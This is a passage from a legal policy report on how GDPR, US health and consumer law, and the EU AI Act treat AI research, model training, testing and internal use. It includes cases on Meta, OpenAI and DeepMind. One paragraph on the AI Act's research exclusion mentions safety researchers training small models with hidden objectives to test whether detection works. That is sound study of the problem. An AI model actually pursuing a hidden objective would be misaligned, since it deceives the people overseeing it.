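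These conditions match the EDPB's factors on ethics, objectives and contribution, partly word for word. The Commission left out requirements for a systematic method, verifiable results or independent researchers, which would make the definition considerably easier for a company to meet. A product team that answered to its managers and published nothing could still argue that it qualified because it was applying psychology in a novel way to make people happier, as long as it could defend its ethics.

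The package would also make research status more valuable. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the package would confirm that reusing data for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose. It would create an exception to the duty to notify people whose data an organization collected directly. A chatbot company that had collected millions of chats could then argue that notifying each user would take disproportionate effort, though it would still have to protect users' rights, for example by announcing the research publicly.

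The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. They welcomed a harmonized definition because it could increase legal certainty, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that they also recommended making the definition clearer.

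Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, a legal blog post, finds hints of a definition in several existing EU laws, but no full definition. The most relevant hint is in the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. One of its recitals excludes company research "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services", which would rule out most A/B tests. The Omnibus would repeal that act. The AI Act also has a research exclusion, but for a different purpose.

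### The Council removes the definition, then rewrites it

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has to agree on any change with the European Parliament. The Council's first draft, from early 2026, dropped the definition. A recital merely listed some things to consider, such as whether the researchers work systematically.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the removal and several others in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's text as an attempt to expand the definition of scientific research. The worry is understandable, because people have weaker rights over their data in every activity that the definition adds. "Expand" is slightly unfair, since recital 159 already includes privately funded research and technological development. But the EDPB can read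 the recital narrowly, and it would have less room to do so if the law itself set out a looser test.

Wyber, who writes from the perspective of universities and libraries, replies that deleting the definition would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case, so researchers would face the same uncertainty they do now. Several governments seem to have agreed, and in April the Council's presidency, the government chairing its meetings, restored the definition at their request. According to the presidency's explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new version draws on the EDPB's guidelines.

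By 22 June the presidency had drafted a negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It defines scientific research as research conducted "in an autonomous and independent manner", with a systematic approach, ethical standards and verifiable, transparent results. The definition keeps the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing. According to a recital, private companies can commission and conduct research and use it for commercial purposes.

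This version may be stricter than the guidelines it came from. The EDPB treats independence as one of six signs, so a company that lacks it can try to compensate with the others. In a statutory definition, independence would normally be a condition. The June draft softens this a little with a recital that still calls these criteria "elements" to take into account, which a company lacking independence could cite in its favour.

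Industry preferred the Commission's version. The European Alliance for Research Excellence argued in a position paper (EARE, 2026) that this version better reflects modern research because it doesn't exclude commercial aims. The alliance also noted that the Omnibus contained a different definition of scientific research in its amendments to the Data Act, a data-sharing law. In June, a group of business federations called the Council's text "unacceptable" in their *Joint Business Statement* (2026), though they objected to the whole package rather than this definition.

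The Council would also allow commercial aims, so they are not really the main disagreement. A company that publishes sound research and profits from it can meet either definition. The Council's definition is harder to meet for a company that will never let anyone check its work.

In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, from November 2026, Science Europe, an association of research organizations, asks lawmakers to define research by its nature and methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. It wants the definition to recognize work such as reproducibility studies, in which researchers repeat an earlier study to see whether the result holds. An emphasis on novelty could make this valuable work look less scientific than a new product feature.

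### Parliament and the question of AI

The Commission's definition of scientific research doesn't mention AI. Wolters Kluwer counted 22 amendments to the definition in Parliament, four of which would delete it. Some members of the liberal Renew group would add that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems "may be topics of scientific research" if the work meets the general conditions. Others would limit this to work done before a product goes on the market. Members on the far left and far right would exclude AI development altogether.

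The Renew amendment would change less than it seems to, because companies already have to meet the general conditions without it. An outright exclusion would have a much bigger effect, and could apply to GSPM AI's study of bias if the researchers had to train a model to do it. Wyber also points out that the Commission is spending heavily to attract AI researchers to Europe, so it would be odd to decide that their core work isn't research.

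Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree as well. According to Wyber, their joint draft report in June largely kept the Commission's definition, but each then proposed a replacement. The proposal from Aura Salla, of the center-right European People's Party (EPP), follows the OECD's standard description of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, would restrict the term to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence on commercial interests.

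The Council also missed its end-of-June target for agreeing on a position, after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, as the Czech industry group AAVIT reports in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The governments agreed on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The definition seems to have survived, because Science Europe's November statement welcomes the progress in the Council's position and suggests further changes to the wording.

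The Council and Parliament would negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But Parliament first needs its own position. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group. For now, the GDPR has no statutory definition of scientific research, and a company that claims research status has to rely on recital 159 and the EDPB's draft factors.

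### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already added a definition of scientific research. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the term covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts if it meets the same test. The act also requires public health studies, but not other research, to be in the public interest.

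All of these texts allow commercial research. They differ in what else they expect from it.

| Text | Independent researchers | Verifiable results | Aim of benefiting society |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB guidelines (draft) | Count in its favor | Count in its favor | Counts in its favor |
| Commission's proposal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Council's June draft | Required | Required | Required |
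| UK act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required only for public health studies |

Under the British test, work counts as scientific research if it can "reasonably" be described that way. A regulator can reject a description that doesn't fit the facts, so in principle a company can't qualify just by choosing a convenient label. The retailer's marketing analysis, for example, wouldn't become scientific research if the retailer renamed its marketing department.

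The internal version of the warmer-chatbot experiment is much more likely to count as scientific research in Britain than under the EDPB's factors. It has a hypothesis, random assignment and a measured outcome, and many people would reasonably call that scientific even if the company never shared the results.

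## Training, improving the service and providing care as purposes for using data

Most AI companies describe their use of personal data as improving a service or training models, not as research. A hospital that works with them may say it is providing care. A company's stated purpose affects which data it can use, what it has to tell people, and whether it must ask them first.

### Stating a purpose in advance

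Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use the data for incompatible ones. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organization considers how closely it is linked to the original purpose, the context in which the data were collected from people, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist. Use for scientific research is presumed to be compatible, but use for "improving the service" is not.

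"Improving the service" is also very vague. It can mean fixing a bug that makes a chatbot lose messages, or training the company's next model on those messages. European regulators addressed such vagueness in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), which the Irish data protection authority had requested. They expect a developer to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and whether it intends to sell the model or use it internally. A developer that doesn't yet know every use should still describe the context it does know.

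The opinion doesn't analyze when a new purpose is compatible with an old one. If the company with the warmer chatbot told users before they started chatting that it would train models on their chats, training was one of its original purposes. If it decided to do so only after seeing the mood ratings, it has to show that training is compatible with the original purpose of answering people's questions.

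### The three-step test

A company also needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one, but a company that trains on millions of people's data usually prefers legitimate interest, which doesn't require it to ask them. The EDPB accepts that this can work for AI if the company passes three steps:

1. **Interest.** The company's interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
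2. **Necessity.** Using the data must serve that interest, and no less intrusive method may be available that would work as well. If the company could achieve its aim with a model that involves no personal data, it fails this step.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This depends on how private the data are, how much the company uses, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect the use.

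Most developers should pass the first step easily. The third is harder, and the EDPB considers people's expectations especially important there because few users understand what an AI company might do with their data. Mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that users expect it.

The EDPB also thinks it may matter whether a chat changes the service only for the person who wrote it or for all customers. Someone who tells a chatbot about a nut allergy probably wants it to remember the allergy when suggesting recipes. They may not expect the conversation to be used to train a model for strangers, although a company could describe both uses as "improvement".

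In a 2023 case about Facebook's data collection, the EU's highest court did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override those of users, especially children, given the scale of the collection, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

A developer can improve its legal position with extra safeguards, such as replacing real names with invented ones or waiting before training on the collected data so that people have time to object. An opt-out that needs no explanation gives people more than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires them to give grounds relating to their own situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling reasons.

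A company that fails the test may still be able to keep its model. If the model retains personal data, the EDPB would decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes later use unlawful. If the company can show that it has made the model anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, though the regulator could still punish the company for the training.

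### Meta's training on public posts

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and on users' interactions with its AI features. A German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the use of the posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. Because the procedure was urgent, the judges examined the evidence only briefly and could not refer questions to the EU's highest court.

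Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional customs that could hold conversations, plan holidays and write texts. The court found this interest specific enough. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it also accepted that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. In the balancing step, the court gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and that users had about six weeks to object.

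The court found that users could expect Meta to train AI on posts they made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had given when it first announced its plans. It found no such expectation for older posts, because training an AI model went far beyond the general product improvements that users might have anticipated. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that AI that merely improves an existing service differs fundamentally from a separate model that anyone can use.

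Taylor Wessing infers that a company may not need to be quite as explicit with users if training improves the same product that collected their data. That would help a company that uses chats to improve its chatbot, at least until it offers the same model to other businesses for unrelated purposes.

The court still allowed Meta to use the older posts, even though users did not expect this use, because it considered the option to object or make posts private sufficient. This seems generous to Meta, since people who don't expect their data to be used are also less likely to look for a way to stop it. The opt-out also doesn't help someone who appears in another person's post, such as a child in a relative's photograph, because only the account holder can object. The court recognized this problem but considered the likely harm small.

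Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, posed a harder legal problem because a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using it. The court accepted that Meta's dataset would contain some. People who had published sensitive facts about themselves had arguably waived the protection, but people whose friends had published such facts about them had not. The court decided that, when a developer isn't deliberately seeking sensitive data, the ban on using it applies only after the affected person asks for it to be removed. Reading the ban literally would make it practically impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe, and the court thought EU lawmakers could not have wanted that. The opposing argument is that lawmakers could have written an exception if they had wanted one.

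The judgment is final, but the parties could still bring ordinary proceedings, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. Meta had changed its plans considerably before the case. After the Irish authority intervened in its first attempt, in June 2024, Meta paused for almost a year. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits that intervention with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical safeguards.

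### OpenAI's "research preview" in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Four months later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned it from using the personal data of people in Italy. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The regulator concluded that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

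This charge was mostly about timing. A company must choose its legal basis before it starts to use the data, and OpenAI had trained the model well before releasing it. Garante Privacy's decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), records that OpenAI and its lawyers began to document a legitimate interest on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. A separate assessment that OpenAI submitted later was undated.

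OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT to advance research and collect feedback, and had not planned or expected a major consumer service. Before the release, it had no office in the EU and offered nothing to people there, so it argued that the GDPR did not apply until people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service.

This argument has some force for the period before the release, since the GDPR doesn't cover every foreign company that collects data from the internet. It is weaker for the period afterwards, because the GDPR applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, even for free, and has no general exception for previews. OpenAI also used the word "research" to explain why it had not expected certain duties, which is different from showing that its work met the GDPR's standards for scientific research.

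The Garante also objected to how OpenAI described its purpose. In March 2023 OpenAI told users in its privacy policy that it used data to provide and improve its services. According to the Garante, users could not tell from this general phrase that OpenAI would train its model on their chats. The policy gave no information to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data were in the training set.

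OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. The Irish authority had formally recognized OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The court decided that the Garante should therefore have transferred the case to Ireland, even for violations that had already ended.

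The court decided the appeal on one of OpenAI's ten grounds (PPC Land, 2026), so it did not rule on the "research preview" argument, the missing legal basis or the vague privacy policy. The other issues now fall to the Irish authority, if it chooses to pursue them. When the judgment came out, the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

The annulled decision was the only final one in Europe about the launch of generative AI under the GDPR, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. But the ban had already led OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice and give people a way to keep their data out of training.

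### A proposed rule for AI

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. The company would have to minimize the data it uses and give people an unconditional right to object.

In theory this changes little, since the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept legitimate interest for training. The unconditional right to object would be stronger than the present one. But EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that regulators and judges could read a special article as a presumption that AI training is lawful. The group also thinks people will struggle to object when they don't know whether a company has their data, which is a good point about any opt-out.

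EDRi is more concerned about the proposals' combined effect. A company could more easily describe the reuse of old data as AI development or scientific research, and would have to tell people less about it. Another provision would let sensitive data remain in an AI system if removing it would take disproportionate effort. That provision would give developers a written exception for part of the problem that the Cologne judges had to solve by interpretation.

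The Omnibus is still only a proposal, so for now companies have to pass the existing three-step test.

### The Royal Free and "direct care"

Hospitals can use data to provide care, a purpose that software companies normally don't have. Under British rules on medical confidentiality, staff can share a patient's information for that patient's direct care without asking explicitly. For example, someone who agrees to a blood test can expect the laboratory to see their name.

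In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, began working with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to develop an app called Streams. The app alerts doctors when a patient's blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. It relied on a formula that the National Health Service (NHS) already used and did not use machine learning.

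The Trust gave DeepMind partial records of about 1.6 million patients, some several years old. DeepMind processed the data for the Trust, which remained legally responsible for them. The Trust said it needed the records for "clinical safety testing", to make sure Streams worked before doctors relied on it. It defended this testing as part of direct care, which would allow it to assume patients' consent.

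Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the NHS on patient confidentiality, disagreed. In a February 2017 letter to the Trust, she wrote that it had transferred the data to test an app, not to treat the patients, and that the patients would not reasonably have expected this.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017. It applied the Data Protection Act 1998, which predates the GDPR, and found several failings:

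- The Trust had not properly told patients what it was doing. Someone who had visited an emergency department years before would not expect a technology company to receive their records to test an app.
- Patients could not object, because they did not know about the testing.
- The ICO was not persuaded that the Trust needed 1.6 million records to test whether the app was safe.
- The Trust's original contract with DeepMind did not do enough to limit the data to what the testing required.

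The Trust's argument deserves some sympathy, because an app should be tested before anyone uses it to provide care in the future. An untested app could miss a dying patient, and invented records may not reveal errors that real, messy hospital data would expose. But the people whose records the Trust used to test Streams were not receiving care through the app at the time, and most of them might never need it. Julia Powles and Hal Hodson made a similar objection in a 2017 article on the project, noting that direct care involves a relationship between a clinician and a particular patient.

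The ICO did not fine the Trust or order it to abandon Streams, which doctors had begun to use. The Trust instead promised to establish a proper legal basis for future trials, assess their effects on privacy, and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the Trust's use of Streams was lawful. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the dataset. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim to represent them all. The regulator's decision therefore remains the main authority on whether testing counts as care.

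### Quality improvement under US health-privacy law

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. A hospital can use patients' records without their permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". These operations include quality assessment and improvement, as long as producing generalizable knowledge isn't the "primary purpose" of any resulting study.

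HIPAA defines research in the same words as the Common Rule. To use identifiable records for research, a hospital normally needs each patient's written authorization, or a waiver from an IRB or a similar privacy board. It can share records without an authorization or waiver if it removes names and most other direct identifiers and the recipient signs an agreement restricting how the records are used. HIPAA does not apply to records that the hospital has fully de-identified.

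The same training run could therefore fall on either side of the line:

| What happens | Likely category |
|---|---|
| A hospital trains a model on its own records to spot infections sooner on its own wards | Operations |
| A hospital trains the same model to show that the method works for patients in general | Research |
| A software vendor trains on a hospital's records to build a product for other customers | Usually neither treatment nor the hospital's operations |

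The first two projects could use identical code and records. The hospital's main aim decides the category, and the hospital normally records that aim itself. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it recognized that aims can change. A hospital that starts a project to improve its own care, and later decides to generalize the results, should document the change. This record can protect an honest hospital, but it would also help one that wanted to avoid the research rules at the start.

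The vendor has less freedom to choose its own label. It can use identifiable records only as HIPAA and its contract with the hospital allow, so it generally can't use them to develop its own products. Contracts therefore often let the vendor de-identify the records first, after which it can train on them without HIPAA's limits.

HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots. If a patient pastes their test results into one, the company that runs it may receive much the same information as the hospital but have none of these duties, so consumer protection law matters more.

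### Children's data and changes of terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law on the online privacy of children under 13. An online service for children must generally get a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal data. Amendments that the FTC published in April 2025 also require separate consent before the service discloses the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC gave most companies a year to comply.

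In its explanation of the rule, the FTC said that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral to a service. If a homework app can't work without sending a child's question to another company for an answer, it could do so without the parent's separate permission, but it would need that permission to let the company train a model on the question. Calling the training "service improvement" wouldn't change this, because the test is whether the service needs the disclosure.

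This requirement concerns sharing data with others, so an app that trains its own model on data it has properly collected doesn't need the separate consent. It still has to tell parents what it does, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. The FTC had already acted on retention in 2023, when it accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for too long, partly to improve its speech recognition. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

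For adults, the FTC relies mostly on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

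Under the warning, a company can still train on users' data, but if it collected the data under one promise, it can't safely use it for a new purpose without properly telling users and, in some cases, asking their permission. The effect is similar to purpose limitation, but it depends largely on what the company promised. A company that reserved the right to "improve our services" from the beginning will find it easier to argue that it broke no promise.

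### What opting out of training stops

All the major providers of consumer chatbots now train on users' chats by default, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis's summary of a study of five services. Anthropic was the last to change, in September 2025. It notified existing users and asked them to choose, but with the training setting already switched on.

The table compares three providers' terms for ordinary consumers as they stood around the start of 2026. Business customers usually get stronger protection.

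| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to opt out | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Effect on chat history | History remains | History remains | New chats generally disappear from it |
| What can continue for safety | Checks for abuse | Checks for abuse, and training safety systems on flagged chats | Checks for abuse, including by human reviewers |

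Gemini users give up more by opting out because one setting controls both whether Google saves their chats and whether it can use them to improve its services. Someone who wants to return to a draft next week has to allow both. Anthropic's training setting also affects storage, because the company can keep a user's data for five years if the user allows training, rather than the usual 30 days. Users can still delete individual chats sooner.

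Christakis reports that at least two providers treat a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as permission to use the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training, and don't warn the user at that moment. The user may think they are rating only one answer.

"Safety" is the purpose that users can least easily refuse, and for good reason, since someone planning a crime could otherwise switch off the checks. But safety work can also involve training. Anthropic's terms let it use flagged chats to train the models that detect violations of its rules, even if the user has opted out of model improvement. The company can keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety checks for up to seven.

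Christakis recommends that companies give users separate controls for training, product analytics and safety. Currently, turning off training usually only stops the company from reusing the chats to build models. In the warmer-chatbot experiment, a user who had turned off training could still receive the warmer version, and the company could still treat their mood rating as product analytics.

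## Testing, internal use and release under the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to a developer as soon as it collects personal data. The EU's AI Act works more like product-safety law, and most of its duties start only when an AI system leaves development. A company therefore benefits if it can plausibly say it is still testing the system.

Two events end development under the Act. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a customer or for the company's "own use".

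The Act also has two exclusions for research. Both appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes systems and models, along with their output, if the developer made them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for that sole purpose.
- **Article 2(8)** excludes any research, testing or development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

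The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on what a system is for, so it can last as long as the system does. A university that builds a model only to study how proteins fold can rely on it even while its scientists use the model every day. A company that builds a recruitment tool can rely only on the exemption in Article 2(8), which depends on timing and no longer applies once employers start using the tool.

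### Systems made only for science

The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exclusion in Article 2(6) narrow. It doesn't cover a commercial chatbot that a linguist uses to analyze research interviews, because the developer built the chatbot to sell. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns machine-learning researchers that the Act's obligations apply in many more cases than they realize.

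*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, is the most detailed analysis of these provisions. It cites an argument that a developer that releases a system to the public probably loses the exclusion, because such a release is unlikely to have science as its only purpose. If so, calling a similar chatbot release a "research preview" today, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022, would not keep it outside the Act.

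Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt from the Act only until the resulting system reaches the market or enters service. The Act defines neither term. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes any scientific development related to a product, such as improving a production process in a pilot plant.

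Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Some AI safety research would count as scientific under both. Researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a hidden objective, to find out whether they can detect the problem. Others study a model's internal workings to understand how it computes its answers. Work on using computer chips more efficiently, or on a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems, would be product-oriented.

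Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific but far larger than laboratory scale, and the GDPR's description of scientific research doesn't mention scale. Purpose is a better test but hard to apply in a company, because a team that learns how a model represents facts may pass its findings to the people training the next product.

### Development before release

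The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers commercial as well as scientific work. Pistillo divides development into planning, initial training on large datasets, and later training to improve the result. He considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers every stage, but the phrase "any research, testing or development activity" seems broad enough to include them all.

The Act's exclusion for development does not exempt developers from other EU law, including the GDPR. Once the product is released, the AI Act applies to it in full, and the developer of a high-risk system needs records of how it trained and tested that system. A company that ignored the Act until release would have to reconstruct those records.

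The Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as "high-risk." These include systems for listed uses in sensitive areas, such as choosing job applicants or grading students, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Unlike a test on invented applicants, testing a recruitment tool on real applicants can lead to someone being denied a job, even if the company still considers the tool unfinished.

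### Articles 60 and 61: permission and consent

Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people before release. The main conditions are:

- The company writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where it will run the test.
- The authority approves the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company can treat them as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
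- The company registers the test. It must have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can add another six months if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent, and the company protects those who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test, and the company can reverse or disregard anything the system predicts, recommends or decides.

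Under Article 61, the company must explain the test's aims, conditions and expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must date and record each participant's consent and give them a copy. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can demand that the company immediately and permanently delete their personal data. Withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done, which could lead to disputes if it has used a participant's data to adjust the system.

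The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test. This might happen if police had to ask suspects for permission to try profiling software on them. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards. A police department could compare the software's predictions with what its officers found, but it couldn't arrest someone because of a prediction.

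Article 60 is stricter about consent than the US Common Rule, which sometimes lets an IRB waive it. Article 60 has no such waiver, so a company can't skip consent on the grounds that participants might behave differently if they knew about the test, a reason Michelle Meyer relies on in her defense of A/B tests.

The Article 60 rules are also weaker because a product regulator reviews the plan and may approve it by not responding. Article 60 doesn't require an ethics review, though any review required by other laws still applies. The regulator can, however, inspect a test without warning. The company remains liable for damage, must report serious incidents, and must suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately.

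Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, so the status of other real-world tests is unclear. Under the Act's definition, a real-world test counts as a release unless it meets the conditions of Article 60 or takes place in a regulatory sandbox. A company that gives an ordinary chatbot to a few thousand members of the public before launch can't use Article 60, so it has probably placed the chatbot on the market, whatever it calls the trial. The company would usually face little extra burden, because the Act imposes few duties on ordinary chatbots.

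### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, which is still unfinished. The regulation made real-world testing available for more products but left the wording of the two research exclusions unchanged. The new testing and sandbox provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

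Article 60 previously covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but it now also covers products in Section A of Annex I. A new Article 60a lets each EU country allow tests of products in Section B, which mostly fall under their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The new law also moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Real-world testing outside a sandbox | When the high-risk requirements apply |
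|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Recruitment, education, policing | Article 60, as before | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, toys | Article 60, newly available | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, trains, machinery | Article 60a, if the country allows it | Mostly through each product's own law |

A country that wants to use Article 60a must adopt a testing framework and notify the European Commission before implementing it. The framework must include most of Article 60's protections, such as consent, the time limit and the right to withdraw. It must also require the company and the relevant authority to agree on a plan. Article 60a does not provide for approval by silence.

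The later dates in the last column give a company that only wants to avoid work under the AI Act little reason to call its launch a test. Until December 2027, a company that tests a recruitment tool under Article 60 needs approval and each participant's consent, while a company that puts the same tool on the market doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. It may not have to meet them afterwards either, unless it significantly changes the tool's design or intends it for public authorities. The GDPR and employment law still protect applicants.

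### What a regulatory sandbox waives

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which a company develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with an authority. Each EU country must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-wide sandbox for some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

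A sandbox mainly waives fines. If a company keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for infringing the AI Act. For many infringements, those fines can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

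A company remains liable for harm its system causes during sandbox testing, so an injured person can still claim compensation. The authority can suspend the test if the company can't adequately reduce a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance, but the report doesn't certify the product.

Article 61's consent rules apply to tests outside sandboxes. For a real-world test inside a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on suitable safeguards, so the people in the test may depend on the safeguards the authority negotiates for them.

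Sandboxes also let developers reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to build systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment or transport. The data must be necessary for meeting the high-risk requirements, and developers can use them only if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. A company building a general-purpose chatbot would find it hard to qualify. Developers must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not use them to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete them afterwards. This exception might have helped DeepMind and the Royal Free test their kidney app if the law had existed and the app had used AI.

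### A model used only inside the company

AI developers often use new models themselves before anyone else can. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A May 2026 report by the research group METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Employees may use an unreleased model to write code, review contracts or help develop its successor.

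California's law on frontier AI expressly mentions internal use, but the AI Act doesn't, and whether the Act covers it is an open question. Pistillo thinks it generally does and gives four arguments for systems, meaning models combined with the software and permissions that let them do useful work:

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. This is the most direct argument, because "own use" is in the definition.
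2. A company may also place a system on the market by using it in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example. But few people would say that a tool nobody outside the company can get is on the market, and Pistillo admits that this reading nearly erases the difference between the two events.
3. The Act covers "deployers" in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. A company whose engineers in Paris use its coding agent would qualify.
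4. The Act can cover a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. An American laboratory might run a research agent only in California but send the results to colleagues in Paris.

Together these arguments make a good case for covering internal systems in Europe. They are weaker for a company that keeps both its system and the output away from its EU staff. It is also still unclear how courts will interpret the phrase "in the Union".

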